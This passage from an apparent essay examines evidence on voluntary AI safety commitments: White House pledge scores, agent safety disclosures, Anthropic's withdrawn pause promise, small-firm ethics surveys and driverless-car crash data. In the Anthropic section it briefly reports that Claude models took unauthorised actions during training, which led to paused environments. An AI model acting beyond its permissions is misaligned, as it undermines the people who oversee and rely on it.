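In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model.

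*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators of whether it had met the eight commitments, using evidence from the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%.

The 16 companies did worst on their commitment to protect model weights, with an average score of 17% across three indicators. Eleven of them scored zero.

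Secrecy probably explains part of that low score, since describing defences in detail helps attackers. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some signatories also had little to protect. Meta, one of the eleven, was giving away the weights of its main models, and Wang and colleagues note that a few of the others mostly don't develop models. The 17% is therefore a poor measure of how easily someone could steal a model.

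The 52% could also overstate what the commitments achieved. A company earned a point for publishing evidence of safety work even if it would have done that work anyway. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, and several had large safety teams before 2023. Wang and colleagues say it's impossible to tell from public information whether the commitments changed the companies' conduct. Nobody scored similar companies that hadn't signed. That kind of comparison showed how little Responsible Care had done to reduce chemical emissions.

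Wang and colleagues recommend promises that name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The invoice firm could meet that standard by promising to publish a yearly count of the forged test bills its software paid. Customers would have no way to tell whether the firm had broken a vaguer promise, such as one to "take fraud seriously".

### What makers of agents publish about testing

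Staufer and colleagues looked for evidence of safety testing for 30 widely used AI agents as of the end of 2025. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself. The rest had at most a document about the underlying model, which can't show what happens once the model has access to a customer's email and bank account.

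The index leaves out agents built for one field, such as legal analysis, so the invoice software wouldn't qualify however many people used it. The closest products it covers are 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for work such as sales and customer support. Their makers published even less about safety than the makers of chat agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66% of the safety entries for these platforms, compared with 44% for chat agents.

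HubSpot's Breeze agents are a typical case. HubSpot holds certificates for data security and hired an outside firm to try to break in, but it published neither the method nor the results. Breeze was also one of four products for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running agent. They observe that makers of business platforms mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance and data protection. This may be because corporate buyers use questionnaires about data protection, while few buyers ask how often an agent does the wrong thing.

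The lack of published documents doesn't prove that developers ran no tests. Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct their entries, and only four sent substantive comments. Some of the others may have had good results but no interest in responding to academics. But a customer choosing between two agents, like the researchers, has to judge them without those results.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

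Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of an AI company making a promise that would be costly to keep and then withdrawing it. The first version, from September 2023, set out the safeguards Anthropic would need as its models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pause training or release if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

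Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they would help somebody make a weapon. Slower laboratory studies were more informative, but more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had also done less than the company hoped. Anthropic added that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards it would eventually need, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

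Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that competition was the main reason. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, less responsible developers would take the lead. Semafor quotes an executive who said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to develop filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have now done so. They add that these policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic is judging its own work, and its rivals might have written such policies anyway. Still, the spread of these policies is better evidence than the White House commitments that a voluntary promise influenced other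 companies. Anthropic also kept its existing protections and gave up only a promise about future models.

Critics object that other people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks this made it more acceptable to work there, but he also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. These views are compatible, since someone may be right to break a promise they can't sensibly keep and still deserve less trust afterwards. Mowshowitz expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

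The promise was always weaker than it sounded, because an earlier version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund never thought a pause was likely. They point out that a company that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has a reason not to admit that the model has crossed it. They prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow, but they would have liked more firm commitments, such as a minimum number of safety staff. They add that the public still has to rely largely on Anthropic's own account of its risks.

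Later in the year, Anthropic slowed down anyway. In August, while OpenAI was adding precautions for a new model, Anthropic said that a pause wouldn't be necessary if it followed its safeguards (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). By 1 September, Anthropic had disclosed pausing some training environments after its models took unauthorised actions, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)).

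On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in releases.

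The delay came nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, so the promise can't have compelled it. The summer's incidents or public criticism may explain it. Twelve days before the delay, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) had announced a statement accusing the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The delay may also have hurt the company less than it seems. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Six weeks is not very long, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news.

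The invoice firm can learn from this to separate what it will do alone from what it will do only if others join. It can promise unconditionally to keep its bank keys away from the model, because no competitor can prevent that. If it would limit the pressure on small suppliers only as long as its main rivals did too, it should say so before any supplier relies on the limit.

### What small firms do

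Most of the research on small AI firms predates ChatGPT. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies, two of which had fewer than 25 employees. All six said that taking ethics into account was useful for their organisation, but that their development practices did not do so.

The head of development at one of the small firms, which made healthcare software, thought the AI ethics debate hardly affected anyone except Google and a few others. Many toolmakers would probably say the same about AI safety today. But his firm did a good deal of careful work because medical regulations required it. He added that the rules made his team think about ethics even less, since somebody else had already decided what they must do.

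The interviewees also had not acted on all of their concerns. All five companies wanted their developers to be able to see how their systems worked, but only three had taken clear steps towards this. In a later study of start-up-like settings, the same research group met developers who set ethical questions aside because they were building "just a prototype". The invoice firm could easily think the same about version 3 until a customer starts using it.

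In *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), James Bessen, Stephen Michael Impink and Robert Seamans surveyed 225 start-ups and found that 58% had a set of AI principles. Some of these had dropped training data or turned down business because of them. Start-ups were more likely to take such costly steps if they had experience with privacy regulation or shared data with a large technology company.

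Impink (2024), in *AI Startups and Ethics*, explains that these steps are hard for a small firm because it has no legal department and little spare money, and may need every customer it can get. He also suggests that a large partner might make a difference because a start-up's biased product can become the partner's problem too. This fits the finding about data sharing, but firms that large companies choose as partners may have been more careful to begin with. The start-ups also reported on their own conduct, and those proud of it may have been more willing to answer.

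Having principles may not change what programmers do. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill asked 63 students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 invented situations. They first told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. The researchers detected no difference between those participants' decisions and the decisions of people who hadn't seen the code.

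The experiment tested only the effect of reading a general document once, so it doesn't show that training or a manager's example would also fail. It does suggest that the invoice firm shouldn't count a page of principles on its website as safety work. A payment program that rejects unapproved bills works the same way whether or not its programmer remembers the principles.

No comparable survey or interview study of small AI firms seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. This is a serious gap because start-ups in 2022 often trained their own models on data they had collected, while toolmakers today usually rent a model and give it permission to act, so questions about training data don't cover most of what could now go wrong.

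### Driverless cars and harm on the road

Automated driving is the best place to look for an effect of voluntary safety practice on harm, because companies that run driverless cars in the United States have to report their crashes. Most software companies don't have to count the people they harm. A driverless car is also a narrow tool, since it does only one job, though with almost complete autonomy.

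Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, measures these cars against human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By June 2025 the cars had driven 96 million miles, and Waymo reported 91% fewer serious crashes and 80% fewer crashes with any injury.

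Waymo's own employees made these comparisons, but outsiders can check the data on its cars against the company's reports to the government. The data on human drivers is less certain because drivers don't report every minor crash, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Insurance claims avoid some of this problem. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, while human drivers would be expected to cause about 78 and 26 over the same distance.

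The evidence on deaths is much weaker because fatal crashes are rare. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. This is the same rule of three used earlier for invoices. Waymo had driven about a third of the required distance by mid-2025.

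Waymo has also published *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Francesca Favarò and colleagues, which explains how the company builds and reviews its safety case, the argument that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. The safety case covers hazards from the car's hardware and software, from the way the car drives, and from running the service, such as a passenger leaving a door open. The paper doesn't include all the evidence, so an outsider can judge the method but can't check the conclusion.

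Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, argues that a good average safety record isn't enough. A fleet could save lives overall and still put one group of people at greater risk, or drive in ways that would count as negligent in a human. Something like this happened in Austin, Texas, where the school district reported in late 2025 that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Nobody was hurt, so the violations didn't affect the crash figures. Waymo recalled its software that December to fix the problem.

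On the available evidence, Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but this doesn't show how much of the difference is due to voluntary safety practice. Some of it could be because computers don't get drunk, tired or distracted. Measuring the effect of the safety case would require comparing Waymo's cars with the same cars built by a company that hadn't written one.

Waymo also has many reasons to be careful besides its own principles. California requires permits before a company may carry passengers without a driver. Federal regulators have required crash reports since 2021 and can demand a recall. An injured pedestrian can sue, and Alphabet has the money to pay. The company has also spent billions of dollars on its system and expanded slowly, city by city, which few toolmakers could afford to do.

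Its former rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, operated under the same California rules and also published safety reports and favourable comparisons with human drivers. On 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise later admitted it had submitted a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Two companies are too few to prove much, but it would have been hard to predict from their voluntary publications alone in the summer of 2023 which one was about to lose its permits.

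### What nobody has measured

Nobody has measured whether voluntary safety work by AI companies reduces harm, or shown that one toolmaker's safety practice changes what other AI companies build. There isn't even a reliable count of how many small toolmakers test their products against fraud or can switch them off.

The effect of safety work on a toolmaker's own product, at least, would be fairly easy to test. Suppose a foundation recruits 40 makers of payment software, picks 20 by lottery to receive a year of paid safety work, and offers the other 20 the same a year later. At $41,000 per firm, the first year would cost $820,000. At the end of that year, an outside tester sends 200 forged invoices that no firm has seen through all 40 products.

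If firms' scores typically differ from their group's average by about 5 percentage points, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. A drop in paid forgeries from 8% to 4% would then be hard to attribute to chance. The result might not hold for careless firms, which would be less likely to volunteer.

The same trial couldn't measure how safety work affects where the industry is heading. All 40 firms sell in one market. If the first 20 taught customers to expect an approval step, the other 20 would have to add one too, and the difference between the groups would disappear because the safety work had succeeded.
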